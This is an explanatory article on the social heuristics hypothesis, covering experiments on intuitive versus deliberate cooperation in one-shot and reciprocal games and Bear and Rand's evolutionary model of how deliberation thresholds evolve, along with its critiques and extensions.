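# The evolution of intuitive cooperation and deliberate defection

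## Why people cooperate with strangers they will never meet again

The social heuristics hypothesis, a theory in psychology and behavioural economics, holds that people help strangers out of habit, even when helping leaves them worse off and can bring them nothing in return. Cooperation usually benefits people in daily life, so it becomes their quick response, and they drop it only when they stop to think and see that this time it will not benefit them. David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak drew wide attention to the idea in 2012 with experiments in which people who decided quickly gave more money to a common pool, and Adam Bear and Rand later built an evolutionary model of it. Other researchers dispute both the experiments and the view of human motives behind them. Some have recently studied the same question in language models that reason before they answer.

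### The prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game

To cooperate, in this literature, is to pay a cost so that someone else receives a benefit. The standard model of the problem is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating costs the player an amount c and gives the partner a larger amount b. Defecting costs nothing and gives nothing. The player's own payoff is then:

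| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | b − c | −c |
| Player defects | b | 0 |

Suppose a cooperator gives up c = 1 so that the partner gains b = 3. Two cooperators earn 2 each and two defectors earn nothing, so the pair does best if both cooperate. But whatever the partner does, a player earns 1 more by defecting than by cooperating. Two players who each follow their own interest therefore both earn nothing.

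Many experiments on the hypothesis use the public goods game, a version for more than two people. Cone and Rand (2014), in *Time Pressure Increases Cooperation in Competitively Framed Social Dilemmas*, gave each member of a group of four 40 cents to keep or put into a common pool. The experimenters doubled the pool and split it evenly among the four. If a player puts in g cents and the whole group puts in a total of G, that player earns 40 − g + G/2 cents. If all four give everything, each earns 80 cents. If one player keeps the 40 cents while the other three give theirs, that player earns 100 cents and the others earn 60 each.

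Each cent a player gives pays half a cent back to the giver and half a cent to each of the other three players. Someone who gives the full 40 cents therefore loses 20 cents, while the three strangers gain a total of 60 cents.

People give a good deal in such games, and confusion about the rules explains little of it. Isler, Gächter and colleagues (2021), in *Contextualised strong reciprocity explains selfless cooperation despite selfish intuitions*, ran a similar four-person game online with British participants, who held 10 tokens each. Those who decided with no time limit contributed 6.58 tokens on average. Only 44% of the people who played this version could say afterwards which choice would earn them the most. But across this version and a second one, in which players took tokens out of a full pool, people who understood this still contributed 6.13 tokens, against 6.61 among those who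 did not.

### Why this is a puzzle

Evolutionary game theory treats behaviour as competing strategies. Strategies that earn more become more common, either because their carriers leave more offspring or because other people copy them. In the prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator gives up c so that a partner gains b. If a share x of a population cooperates and people meet at random, cooperators earn xb − c on average and defectors earn xb. Defectors earn c more whatever the value of x, so cooperators dwindle until none remain.

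For natural selection to favor cooperation, something about who meets whom, or what happens afterward, has to make cooperating more advantageous than defecting. Rand and Nowak list five arrangements that can do this in *Human cooperation*: repeated encounters between the same two individuals, reputation, clustering of cooperators, competition between groups, and helping kin.

Cooperation can be the better choice when two players may meet again. Suppose that cooperating gives the partner b and takes c from the cooperator, and that after each round the same two players meet again with probability w. If both play tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move, each earns b − c per round for an average of 1/(1 − w) rounds. A player who always defects against tit-for-tat gets b once and nothing afterwards. Cooperating is therefore better than always defecting when (b −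 c)/(1 − w) is greater than b, or equivalently when w is greater than c/b. If b is 3 and c is 1, the chance of meeting again must be more than one in three. Against a partner who always defects, tit-for-tat loses c in the first round and never recovers it, so the best reply is still to defect.

In a reciprocal game, repetition, reputation or sanctions give the interaction later consequences, so cooperating benefits a player if the partner also cooperates. Some papers call this a coordination game, since each player does best by matching the other. A one-shot game is an anonymous interaction with no later consequences, and defecting always gives the individual a higher payoff. *Cooperation, Fast and Slow* (Rand, 2016) makes a corresponding distinction between strategic cooperation, which can benefit the cooperator in the long run, and pure cooperation, which cannot. These terms describe payoffs,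 not motives, so a man who helps a colleague out of warmth is cooperating strategically if the colleague is likely to help him later.

Pure cooperation is hard for the theory to explain. In an anonymous one-shot game, the players are not relatives, will not meet again and cannot earn a reputation, and groups do not compete. None of the five arrangements that the theory uses to explain cooperation is present, yet people still give. Rand and Nowak think people bring habits and norms into the laboratory that formed outside it, where those arrangements do operate. Scholars disagree about what formed. Some hold that competition between groups, or the clustering of cooperators, directly favoured people who are generous even to strangers. Others hold that selection favoured cooperation only where it benefited the cooperator, and that generosity in one-shot games is a spillover from those situations.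 The social heuristics hypothesis takes the second view and adds an account of how the spillover happens in the mind.

### Intuition and deliberation

That account borrows from dual-process theory, the view that decisions result from competition between intuition and deliberation. Psychologists have characterised the pair in many ways. *Cooperation and decision time* (Evans and Rand, 2018) uses a trade-off between ease and flexibility. Intuition is fast and takes little effort, but it responds little to the details of the situation. Deliberation is slower and takes more effort, but it lets a person fit the choice to the case. In a public goods game, someone who sees the words "common project" and gives half is probably relying on intuition, while someone who reads the rules and works out that a cent returns half a cent is deliberating.

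Many psychologists doubt that intuition and deliberation are two distinct kinds of process. These critics argue that speed, effort, awareness and control do not reliably occur together, so a process can be "intuitive" in one respect and "deliberate" in another, and the difference may be one of degree. Evans and Stanovich (2013), who defend the distinction, quote a critic who says that single-system accounts fit the same evidence. Pennycook and colleagues (2018), in *The Mythical Dual-Process Typology*, reply to later critics that a dual-process theory can be based on a single dichotomy and doesn't need the whole list of features. Sherman and Klein (2023) argue that experiments should establish how far any given process has the features of either type.

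The social heuristics hypothesis does not require a sharp line between intuition and deliberation. It requires only that people take less account of the details when they decide faster or with less effort, which could be true whether the two are separate systems or ends of a sliding scale. The objection does affect how experiments should be interpreted. In Cone and Rand's study, the median decision took 9 seconds under time pressure and 21 seconds when people were asked to wait. Nine seconds leaves time for some thought, so such a design compares less deliberation with more.

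### The hypothesis as a chain of claims

The argument starts from the premise that people usually benefit from cooperating in everyday life. Most of their important dealings are with colleagues, friends and family, whom they will see again and who talk to one another. If others cooperate only with those who have cooperated before, then cooperating is in a person's self-interest. Rand and Kraft-Todd (2014), in *Reflection does not undermine self-interested prosociality*, limit this premise to people who live among strong institutions and cooperative norms. They think this describes most participants in laboratory experiments, who come from Western communities.

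When a strategy has repeatedly worked in past dealings, people internalise it as a heuristic, a rule of thumb they apply without reassessing it each time.

People who rely on intuition apply the habit of cooperating even in settings where it does not fit. An online game with three unseen strangers is enough like ordinary teamwork to trigger the habit. *Intuition and Deliberation in the Stag Hunt Game* describes this error as a failure to recognise that the game is one-shot.

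Finally, deliberation corrects the response. A player who thinks about the rules notices that no one will ever know what she gave or repay her, so she keeps the money. Unlike the earlier steps, this one assumes that people who have thought the matter through care mostly about their own earnings. A player who works out the payoffs learns that giving everything costs her 20 cents and brings others 60, but the calculation doesn't determine which fact should matter more to her. The sharpest disputes over the hypothesis are about whether the assumption is true.

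This explanation does not require people to be born cooperative. Rand and Nowak treat the roles of genes and culture as a separate question from spillover. Humans may have inherited a cooperative disposition from ancestors who lived in small groups where nearly every encounter was repeated, or each person may learn that cooperation is a good rule because most of their own relationships last. A quick gift to a stranger therefore does not prove innate goodness, since a well-learned habit would produce it too. The hypothesis usually emphasizes learning, which implies that people who mostly meet defectors should acquire a habit of defecting, whereas a fixed instinct would not change in this way. A cultural explanation also does not require that cooperative groups outcompeted selfish ones, because a custom can spread when individuals adopt what benefits them. *Cultural evolution need not imply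 group selection* (Amir, Jordan and Rand, 2016) describes the usual pairing of culture with group selection as a historical accident.

### What it predicts, and what its rivals predict

The theory predicts that deliberation lowers cooperation in one-shot games, at least among people with cooperative habits. People whose experience has taught them to defect should do so whether they decide quickly or slowly. Frequent participants in economic experiments have had the chance to learn that these games reward keeping the money, so they should also defect at either speed, or at least have a less generous first impulse than newcomers.

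When cooperating serves self-interest, habit and calculation both favor it, so thinking longer should change little. Rand and Kraft-Todd devised a simple case by multiplying contributions to the four-person pool by six instead of two. Each cent then returns a cent and a half to the giver, so a self-interested player who reflects should give everything. If deliberation still lowered giving, the reason would have to be something other than self-interest, such as a dislike of extreme choices. The same reasoning applies in a reciprocal game as long as the partner can be expected to cooperate. Rand and Nowak add that because people learn from repeated dealings the habit of returning what they get, their intuitive response to a partner who has just defected should be to defect.

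The self-control account holds instead that people's first impulse is selfish, and that they cooperate when they have the time and willpower to restrain it. This view is older and more familiar, and *Cognitive load decreases cooperation and moral punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma game* calls it the deliberate-morality view. It predicts that deliberation increases cooperation in one-shot games. By the same logic, deliberation should also increase cooperation in reciprocal games whenever the temptation of an immediate gain threatens a more valuable relationship.

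The two accounts can be reconciled if deliberation comes in degrees. *Rethinking spontaneous giving* suggests that people's first reaction to an unfamiliar situation is selfish, that a little thought lets them see its likeness to familiar ones and apply their cooperative habit, and that further thought makes them selfish again. Cooperation would then rise and fall as deliberation increases, and an experiment could find either effect depending on the range of deliberation it tested. This explanation is coherent but also convenient, since it can fit almost any single result.

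Strong reciprocity is a preference for cooperating when others are expected to, even at a net personal cost. It does not assume that either cooperation or defection is people's first response. Weak reciprocity is cooperation that self-interest can explain. Isler and colleagues measured strong reciprocity by asking participants how much they would give at each possible average contribution by the rest of the group. Keeping the tokens earns a player the most whatever the others do, so a selfish player who understood the game would always answer zero. In the version where players gave to the pool, 2% did so, while 63% gave more when the others gave more.

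| Account | First impulse | Effect of deliberation in one-shot games | Effect of deliberation in reciprocal games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social heuristics hypothesis | Whatever usually pays in daily life, for most people cooperation | Lowers cooperation | Little change where habits are cooperative and partners likely to cooperate |
| Self-control account | Selfish | Raises cooperation | Raises it where a quick gain tempts |
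| Strong reciprocity | Not specified | No fixed direction; cooperation follows what people expect of others | No fixed direction; expectations and self-interest tend to agree |

These answers count against the assumption that reflective people want only to maximise their own earnings. Some of the answers may reflect confusion about the rules, but Isler and colleagues also found that contributions correlated with expectations about the group almost as strongly among participants who understood the game (0.63) as among those who did not (0.66). This correlation does not establish that expectations influenced contributions, because people who have decided to give may then assume that others will too.

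Even if strong reciprocity were firmly established, it would not explain how cooperation evolved. Rand and Nowak treat it as a pattern of behaviour that itself needs explaining, because adding such a preference to the prisoner's dilemma does not make natural selection favour cooperation. It could have evolved through competition between groups, through clustering, or because a partner or an onlooker might later return the favour.

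## The Bear and Rand model step by step

People who habitually cooperate with strangers lose something whenever they give help that won't be returned. The social heuristics hypothesis must therefore explain why selection preserves this habit instead of replacing it with careful thought on every occasion. Adam Bear and David Rand proposed an explanation in their 2016 paper *Intuition, deliberation, and the evolution of cooperation*. They built a mathematical model in which how agents treat each other evolves together with how much they will give up to think about it first. *Co-evolution of cooperation and cognition* (Bear, Kagan and Rand, 2017) extended the model and restated the original equations. Most of the results below follow from those equations by ordinary algebra.

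### Two kinds of game

Agents in the model meet in random pairs. Each pair plays a reciprocal game with probability p and a one-shot game with probability 1 − p. The value of p describes the environment and is the same for everyone. It would be close to 1 in a village where everyone knows each other, and close to 0 among travellers who pass through a station once.

The one-shot game is the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, with cost c and benefit b. The reciprocal game has these payoffs for the player:

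| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | b − c | 0 |
| Player defects | 0 | 0 |

The two games have different payoffs only when one player cooperates and the other defects. In a one-shot game, the defector then gains b and the cooperator loses c, while in a reciprocal game both get zero. In real relationships, a person who exploits a colleague may lose that colleague's help or damage their own reputation, and the colleague can reduce the loss by refusing to help again. Bear and colleagues treat the zeros as the limiting case, in which these later consequences completely cancel the gain and the loss.

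Mosleh and Rand (2018) give a concrete version in *Population Structure Promotes the Evolution of Intuitive Cooperation and Inhibits Deliberation*, where players choose at the start between tit-for-tat and always defecting, and a reciprocal game goes on forever. When the two strategies meet, tit-for-tat loses c once and the defector gains b once, so both payoffs average to zero per round.

With these payoffs, an agent never loses by cooperating in a reciprocal game. It earns b − c if the partner cooperates and zero if the partner defects, while a defector gets zero either way. In the model, cooperation is risky only because some games are one-shot.

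### Intuition, deliberation and the price of thinking

An agent that decides by intuition loses no payoff but cannot tell the two games apart, so it must use the same response in both. If it deliberates, it always learns which game it is playing and can choose a separate response for each. A strategy consists of four numbers: the probability of cooperating by intuition, the probabilities of cooperating after deliberation in a reciprocal game and in a one-shot game, and the deliberation threshold T, which is the largest payoff loss the agent will accept in order to deliberate.

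The cost of deliberating varies between meetings. Someone running for a train may miss it by stopping to think over a request, while someone with a free afternoon loses almost nothing. Bear and colleagues count lost opportunities and attention diverted from other tasks, so deliberating can have a cost even when the thinking itself is no strain. For each meeting, the model draws a cost at random between 0 and d, with every value equally likely. If the cost is at most T, the agent incurs it and deliberates. Otherwise, the agent follows its intuition.

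An agent with threshold T therefore deliberates with probability T/d. The costs it accepts lie between 0 and T and average T/2, so its average deliberation cost per meeting is (T/d) × (T/2), or T²/(2d).

Selection optimises T. The agents inherit or copy it along with the rest of their strategy and do not work out what it should be.

### How much a cooperator should deliberate

Take an agent that cooperates by intuition, and suppose it stops to think. With probability p it discovers that the game is reciprocal and cooperates, as it would have done anyway, so the thought has earned it nothing. With probability 1 − p it discovers that the game is one-shot and defects. This saves it c, whatever the partner does. The expected benefit of deliberating is c(1 − p), and an agent should pay for deliberation up to that amount and no further:

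T = c(1 − p)

The strategy that uses this threshold is the dual-process cooperator. It deliberates in a fraction c(1 − p)/d of its meetings and defects in those that turn out to be one-shot. In the rest of its one-shot games, a fraction 1 − c(1 − p)/d, it cooperates by habit and gets nothing back for the cost. (If c(1 − p) is greater than d, deliberation is always worth its price and the agent never uses its intuition at all.)

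The formula predicts that agents deliberate less when p rises, because there are fewer one-shot games to detect. They therefore cooperate in a larger share of the one-shot games that remain. In *When Deliberation Isn't Smart*, Bear and Rand apply this to the workplace. When a company rewards teamwork more reliably, employees gain less by checking whether a favour will go unnoticed, so they do more unnoticed favours. When d is higher, thinking takes more effort, and agents again give more to strangers.

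The benefit to the recipient, b, does not appear in the formula. Once a population consists of dual-process cooperators, increasing b does not make one-shot gifts more common, because withholding a gift saves the giver c regardless of b. In experiments, however, people give more when the recipient gains more. Bear and colleagues reproduce that pattern by letting agents make mistakes when they deliberate.

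### When each habit is stable

In the model, a strategy is stable if, when everyone else uses it, an agent that switches to any other strategy earns less. This is called a strict Nash equilibrium. In evolutionary terms, it means that a rare mutant cannot spread.

Consider a population of dual-process cooperators. They cooperate in every reciprocal game, whether or not they have thought about it, so an agent living among them does best to cooperate in all reciprocal games and defect in all one-shot games. Deliberation achieves this and intuition cannot. An agent whose intuition is to cooperate makes its mistakes in one-shot games, where it throws away c, and the expected loss each time it relies on intuition is c(1 − p). If its intuition is to defect, it makes its mistakes in reciprocal games, where it forgoes b − c, and the expected loss is p(b − c). Cooperating is the better habit when

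c(1 − p) < p(b − c), which simplifies to p > c/b.

Allowing agents to deliberate does not change the result of this comparison, because an agent whose habit loses more must also deliberate more to override it, which lowers its payoff further. The same ratio, c/b, governs tit-for-tat, where the chance of another round with the same partner must exceed it. Here, the chance that a meeting is reciprocal must exceed it instead.

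The intuitive defector, which always defects and never deliberates, is stable at every value of p below 1, as long as agents meet at random. In a population of intuitive defectors, a mutant that cooperates by habit gains nothing in reciprocal games, where its partners defect and both get zero, and it loses c in one-shot games. A mutant that deliberates does no better, because deliberating lowers its payoff and its partners defect even when it learns that the game is reciprocal.

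When p is greater than c/b, the model has at least two equilibria: a population of intuitive cooperators who sometimes deliberate, and a population of defectors who never deliberate.

### Why thinking does not make defectors cooperate

The dual-process defector is the model's counterpart to the self-control account. An agent with this strategy defects by intuition but cooperates when it deliberates and finds that the game is reciprocal. The strategy fails even though it sounds sensible, and the reason is probably the least intuitive part of the model.

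For a dual-process defector, deliberating helps only if the game is reciprocal and the partner cooperates too. If the partner follows the same strategy, it cooperates only when it has also deliberated. Write T′ for the partner's threshold. The partner then deliberates with probability T′/d, and the expected benefit of deliberating is

p(b − c) × T′/d.

Suppose b = 4, c = 1, d = 1 and p = 0.25. If everyone else has a threshold of 0.6, deliberation is worth 0.25 × 3 × 0.6 = 0.45, so an agent with a threshold of 0.45 does better than the rest. Once all agents have moved to 0.45, deliberation is worth only about 0.34, and once they have moved to 0.34, it is worth about 0.25. Each agent does best by deliberating a little less than its partners, so the threshold falls towards zero and the population becomes intuitive defectors. Bear and colleagues describe this as a race to the bottom.

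Thoughtful defectors do best by deliberating less than their partners only while p(b − c) is smaller than d, which in the example means p below one third. When reciprocal games are more common, an agent whose partners already deliberate does best by deliberating more than they do, and the population could climb towards deliberating every time. Dual-process cooperators could then invade it. Agents who always deliberate cooperate in every reciprocal game, but they deliberate even when it takes a lot off their payoff. At p = 0.5, each earns 1.5 from reciprocal games and loses 0.5 to deliberation, which leaves 1. A dual-process cooperator among them also earns 1.5 from reciprocal games. It loses 0.25 by cooperating in half of the one-shot games but only 0.125 to deliberation, which leaves 1.125.

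Deliberating in order to cooperate is therefore worthwhile only when partners can be relied on to cooperate. Where reciprocal games are common enough to sustain such partners, agents get a higher payoff by cooperating without deliberating. Always deliberating is stable only if deliberation reduces payoffs so little that intuitive cooperators would always deliberate too, in which case intuition no longer affects anyone's behavior.

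The 2016 paper concluded from this that selection never favours a strategy in which deliberation increases cooperation. Deliberation is either absent, as in intuitive defectors, or it turns some cooperation in one-shot games into defection. This conclusion holds under the paper's assumptions, but *A general evolutionary framework for the role of intuition and deliberation (2017)* shows that it depends on all deliberation costs between 0 and d being equally likely. It also depends on intuition being unable to distinguish between kinds of game.

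### Which stable strategy selection favours

When both equilibria exist, stability alone doesn't determine which one evolves. Evolutionary game theorists often use risk dominance to predict the outcome. One stable strategy risk-dominates another if it earns more when each makes up half the population. The risk-dominant strategy can take over from a starting share of less than half, so random events are more likely to tip a population towards it than away from it.

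Applying the test takes four payoffs. Let s stand for the share of one-shot games in which a dual-process cooperator cooperates, so that s = 1 − T/d. The average payoff to the strategy named on the left is then:

| | Against a dual-process cooperator | Against an intuitive defector |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-process cooperator | p(b − c) + (1 − p)s(b − c) − T²/(2d) | −(1 − p)sc − T²/(2d) |
| Intuitive defector | (1 − p)sb | 0 |

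When two dual-process cooperators meet, each earns b − c in every reciprocal game. In one-shot games, each loses c with probability s and gains b with probability s, and each also bears the cost of its own deliberation. A dual-process cooperator that meets an intuitive defector earns nothing in reciprocal games, loses c in a share s of one-shot games, and again bears the cost of deliberation. The defector gains b in those same one-shot games and nothing in reciprocal ones. Two intuitive defectors earn nothing from each other.

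In a population that is half and half, each strategy meets both kinds of partner equally often, so it is enough to add up each row. The dual-process cooperator is ahead when

p(b − c) + (1 − p)s(b − c) − (1 − p)sc − T²/d > (1 − p)sb.

The terms containing b and s cancel, since a gift in a one-shot game is worth the same to whoever receives it. This leaves

p(b − c) − 2c(1 − p)s − T²/d > 0.

Substituting s = 1 − T/d and T = c(1 − p) gives the condition for risk dominance:

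p(b − c) − 2c(1 − p) + c²(1 − p)²/d > 0.

The first term is the advantage of cooperating in reciprocal games. The second is the payoff an agent would lose in one-shot games if it always cooperated. The third is the part of that loss that deliberation prevents, minus the payoff the agent gives up to deliberate. Because the third term is positive, the ability to think and defect makes it easier for a cooperative habit to evolve. Without deliberation, the condition would be p > 2c/(b + c), which is also what the formula approaches as d becomes very large.

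### The example with b = 4, c = 1 and d = 1

Bear and colleagues illustrate the model with a benefit of 4, a cost of 1 and a maximum deliberation cost of 1. The dual-process cooperator is stable when p is above 1/4. The condition for risk dominance becomes

3p − 2(1 − p) + (1 − p)² > 0, or p² + 3p − 1 > 0,

which holds when p is greater than (√13 − 3)/2, about 0.303. Between 0.25 and 0.303 a population of dual-process cooperators could hold out against a rare defector, but selection still favours intuitive defectors overall. Agents that cooperated by habit and could not deliberate would need p to exceed 0.4.

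Because c and d are both 1 here, the threshold T is 1 − p, and a dual-process cooperator cooperates in a share p of its one-shot games. The last column of the table gives the share of the population at which dual-process cooperators earn the same average payoff as intuitive defectors. Above that share, they earn more.

| p | T | One-shot games in which a dual-process cooperator cooperates | Share of the population it needs in order to spread |
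|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 30% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 80% | 7.5% |

At p = 0.5, a dual-process cooperator deliberates in 50% of its meetings and cooperates in 50% of its one-shot games. At p = 0.8, it deliberates in 20% of its meetings and cooperates in 80% of its one-shot games. It always cooperates in reciprocal games.

As p increases from zero, the strategy that selection favours changes abruptly at about 0.30. Below that value, selection favours agents that defect in every game, including reciprocal games, where mutual cooperation would benefit both players. Just above it, selection favours agents that cooperate in every reciprocal game and in three out of ten one-shot games. Deliberation peaks at the same point, where T jumps from 0 to about 0.7, and then declines steadily as p increases further.

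At p = 0.5, deliberation benefits the individual but lowers the population's average payoff. Two dual-process cooperators earn an average of 2.125 each per meeting. If both always cooperated without deliberating, each would earn 3. But if only one agent stopped deliberating, it would be worse off, because it would lose c by cooperating in one-shot games that it could have detected at a low deliberation cost, while its partner still defected in half of all one-shot games.

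### What the simulations add

Risk dominance compares two strategies in a population split evenly between them, but real populations need not be evenly split. Simulations let strategies of every kind compete over successive generations. In Yale Scientific's *Cooperating to Understand Cooperation* (2017), Bear said that these generations could represent biological or cultural time.

In the procedure Bear and colleagues describe, one randomly chosen agent changes its strategy each generation. Occasionally it switches to a random strategy, which represents mutation in genetic evolution and experimentation in social learning. Otherwise it copies another agent, and is more likely to copy one that earns more. The chance of copying a given agent is proportional to e raised to the product of that agent's average payoff and a number that sets how strongly payoffs affect copying.

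Bear and Rand then calculated how often each strategy would occur in the long run in a population of 50, assuming that new strategies are rare. The results agreed closely with risk dominance, and the last column of the table suggests why. At p = 0.8, four cooperators appearing together by chance are enough to make cooperation spread. The population would return to defection only if all but three of the cooperators became defectors by chance.

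Mosleh and Rand ran simulations with 100 agents placed on networks. When each agent had many neighbours, so that meetings were close to random, the simulations produced intuitive defectors at low values of p and, above a threshold, dual-process cooperators with T close to c(1 − p). In populations of intuitive defectors, the responses that agents would have given after deliberating drifted around one half, because agents there almost never deliberate and selection therefore has almost no effect on those responses. The threshold in p does not seem to depend on evolution by copying. *Coevolution of cognition and cooperation in structured populations under reinforcement learning (2023)* also finds one when agents adjust their behaviour by reinforcement learning.

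### What assortment changes

So far agents have met at random. The 2016 model also allows for assortment, which means that agents meet others with the same strategy more often than they would by chance. Assortment could arise because relatives live near one another or because people copy their neighbours. An agent meets a partner with its own strategy with probability a, the level of assortment, and otherwise meets someone drawn at random from the population.

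Assortment helps dual-process cooperators invade a population of intuitive defectors. Without it, a lone dual-process cooperator earns nothing in reciprocal games, and intuitive defection is stable at every value of p. If a tenth of a dual-process cooperator's meetings are with its own kind (a = 0.1), it earns b − c in the reciprocal games among them. With b = 4, c = 1 and d = 1, a small number of dual-process cooperators can then invade once p exceeds about 0.64. The threshold for risk dominance falls from 0.30 to about 0.22.

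It also makes deliberation less valuable. Suppose a strategy raises its threshold slightly and so detects a few more one-shot games. Each detection saves the agent c. But a share a of its partners have the same raised threshold, and they now defect on it slightly more often, which costs it b each time. The net saving per one-shot game is c − ab, and the best threshold becomes

T = (c − ab)(1 − p).

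At p = 0.5, an assortment of 0.1 lowers T from 0.5 to 0.3, so dual-process cooperators cooperate in 70% of their one-shot games instead of 50%. Mosleh and Rand observed both effects on sparse networks, where agents with the same strategy form clusters.

If a reaches c/b, the saving disappears and the threshold is zero. Above that level, an agent does better by cooperating even when it knows that the game is one-shot, because enough of the strangers who might help it follow the same strategy. The condition ab > c has the same form as the rule under which selection favours sacrifice for relatives, with assortment in place of kinship. The 2016 paper varied both p and a but described only two outcomes, in which selection favoured either intuitive defectors or agents with a cooperative intuition. More assortment enlarged the range in which selection favoured the cooperative intuition.

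### The objection that the model leaves out altruists

Soon after the paper appeared, Myrseth and Wollbrant argued in *Models inconsistent with altruism cannot explain the evolution of human cooperation* that the model could not describe human beings. They distinguish strategic cooperation from intrinsically altruistic cooperation. Bear and Rand's agents give to strangers only because a habit spills over from settings where it benefits them, whereas Myrseth and Wollbrant believe people often give because they care. They cite strong reciprocity, sympathy with other people's feelings, and "warm glow", the emotional reward of doing good. They also cite brain imaging in which areas associated with reward were more active when people gave to a charity voluntarily.

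Myrseth and Wollbrant argue that altruists would die out in the model. An altruist here is an agent that wants to cooperate even when it knows the game is one-shot. It does as well as anyone in reciprocal games, but in one-shot games it loses c by cooperating, so an agent that defects there even occasionally earns more. Even a population made up entirely of altruists would not survive the arrival of selfish players. Because many people evidently are altruists, Myrseth and Wollbrant conclude that a useful model must have at least one equilibrium that contains them. They told Yale Scientific that people often help because they feel it is the right thing to do.

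Bear and Rand replied that their model is consistent with altruism and helps to explain how it evolved. If altruism is a kind of behaviour, they are right. An agent that gives up c so that a stranger gains b, in a game where it can get nothing in return, has behaved altruistically, and at p = 0.5 dual-process cooperators do this in half of their one-shot games. The strategy as a whole survives because cooperation benefits the agent in other games. That explains the altruistic act, but the agent still loses c when it performs one.

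Even if altruism is defined as a motive, it does not immediately follow that the critics are right. The model's agents have no feelings, and their payoffs represent offspring or imitators, not satisfaction. A cooperative intuition is whatever makes an agent help without checking the details, and in humans that could well be sympathy or the expectation of a warm glow. Someone who helps both strangers and people they deal with repeatedly, because others' distress upsets them, would have a cooperative intuition in this sense. The model would then explain why people have that feeling. Myrseth and Wollbrant seem to infer from the habit's evolutionary benefit that the cooperation is "rooted in self-interest". But a habit can spread because it benefits the people who have it, even if they don't have that benefit in mind.

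Up to this point the dispute is largely about a word, but it becomes substantive when the agent deliberates. A dual-process cooperator always defects when it recognises a one-shot game. A person whose sympathy survived reflection would still give, and Myrseth and Wollbrant are right that selection removes any strategy that does so when agents meet at random. Experiments can test whether people still give after reflection. Isler and colleagues' participants gave generously even when they could say which choice would earn them the most, though some may have worked this out only when the experimenters asked. If most of them knew it when they gave, the baseline model describes their first impulse better than their considered choice.

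Even so, reflective altruists survive in the model when assortment exceeds c/b, contrary to Myrseth and Wollbrant's claim that it excludes them altogether. In the example, more than a quarter of all meetings would have to be between agents matched by strategy, not counting matches that occur by chance. Anonymous strangers in an online experiment are not matched in this way. To explain their generosity by assortment, one would have to assume that assortment shaped people's considered preferences in some earlier setting and that those preferences persisted. This is again an argument from spillover, now applied to deliberation as well as habit.

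## How the result changes when the assumptions change

Bear and Rand's agents know nothing about which kind of game they face until they deliberate, and they never misjudge it once they have. Their deliberation costs are spread evenly over a range, they settle on one course of action at the start of each game, and they usually meet at random. Some of these simplifications matter little, but others determine whether intuitive cooperation or deliberate defection can evolve at all.

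### Deliberation that can be wrong

Someone who thinks hard about whether she will see a person again may still get it wrong, because she lacks information or gets confused. Bear and colleagues therefore assume that an agent who deliberates has probability y of correctly identifying whether the game is one-shot or repeated. The stable strategies are still the intuitive defector and the habitual cooperator, but the habitual cooperator now deliberates less.

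Thinking has acquired a drawback. In a one-shot game it still saves the agent c, but only when the verdict is right. In a reciprocal game, a wrong verdict leads the agent to defect on a partner who would have cooperated, and it forgoes b − c. If we ignore the small chance that the partner makes the same mistake, deliberation is worth

c(1 − p)y − p(b − c)(1 − y).

With the usual values of b = 4, c = 1 and d = 1, and deliberation that is right 90% of the time, the threshold T is 0.9 − 1.2p. At p = 0.5, T is about 0.3, compared with 0.5 for infallible agents. T reaches zero at p = 0.75, and beyond that point agents cooperate in every game without deliberating, a strategy Bear and colleagues call the intuitive cooperator. If deliberation is right only 75% of the time, agents stop deliberating once p reaches 0.5.

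The benefit b had no effect on the threshold T in the baseline model. Now a higher b lowers T, because losing a relationship by mistake does more harm when the relationship is more valuable. At p = 0.5 and 90% accuracy, raising b from 4 to 6 lowers T from about 0.3 to 0.2, and the share of one-shot games in which the agent cooperates rises from 73% to 82%.

Inaccurate deliberation can lower cooperation in reciprocal games even among Bear and colleagues' own agents, although the paper concludes that it never does. A habitual cooperator that deliberates with 90% accuracy defects by mistake in one reciprocal game out of ten, whereas its habit would have cooperated in all of them. Bear and colleagues also suggest that deliberation sometimes only rationalises the intuitive choice. Random errors are a poor model of that, because a cooperator that rationalises its habit still cooperates, so it wastes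 the effort of thinking but doesn't lose a relationship.

### Intuition that notices something

People quickly form impressions of whether someone is likely to matter to them later, sometimes from an accent, a uniform or a familiar street. When Bear and colleagues let intuition distinguish reciprocal from one-shot games with some accuracy, a new strategy became possible, which they named the dual-process attender. It intuitively cooperates when the game looks reciprocal and defects when it looks one-shot. When it deliberates, it corrects any wrong impression.

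Suppose intuition is right 75% of the time and deliberation is always right. An attender acting on intuition cooperates in 25% of one-shot games and 75% of reciprocal games. After deliberating, it cooperates in no one-shot games and all reciprocal games. Deliberation therefore raises its cooperation in reciprocal games, which never happens for a dual-process cooperator. With b = 4, c = 1 and d = 1, attenders risk-dominate intuitive defectors once p exceeds about 0.19, so some cooperation can evolve in environments where the baseline model has only defectors.

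Attenders also deliberate more as reciprocal games become more common, whereas dual-process cooperators deliberate less. An attender's worst error is to defect on a willing partner, which loses 3 in this example, while a wasted gift loses 1. Attenders risk the larger loss more often when more games are reciprocal, so their threshold rises from about 0.32 at p = 0.2 to about 0.45 at p = 0.5.

Better intuition can thus lead agents to rely on intuition less. Intuitive defectors have no reason to deliberate, because a partner who hasn't deliberated will defect anyway. Among attenders, a partner may cooperate on a first impression, so it is worth deliberating about whether to cooperate too.

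At around p = 0.5, however, selection stops favouring attenders and favours dual-process cooperators, who ignore their impressions and cooperate whenever they rely on intuition. This is because a judgement that a game is one-shot, if right with probability y, is worth acting on only if c(1 − p)y > p(b − c)(1 − y). The same condition governs mistaken deliberation. When reciprocal games are common, a 75% reliable impression isn't reliable enough to justify the risk of defecting in one.

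Other modellers have found that selection can favour ignoring available information, so an inflexible habit need not be a sign of limited mental capacity. In *Uncertainty about social interactions leads to the evolution of social heuristics*, van den Berg and Wenseleers (2018) simulated agents who were unsure what kind of interaction they faced. Even intermediate uncertainty led to the evolution of simple strategies that ignored information about the interaction and nearly doubled the rate of cooperation.

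Bear and colleagues think that people behave like attenders in much of everyday life, where they quickly sort others into insiders and outsiders. Deliberation could then increase cooperation by making someone reconsider a stereotype that had led her to dismiss a possible partner. Anonymous online experiments provide few cues for this sorting, so Bear and colleagues expect people there to behave more like dual-process cooperators than attenders.

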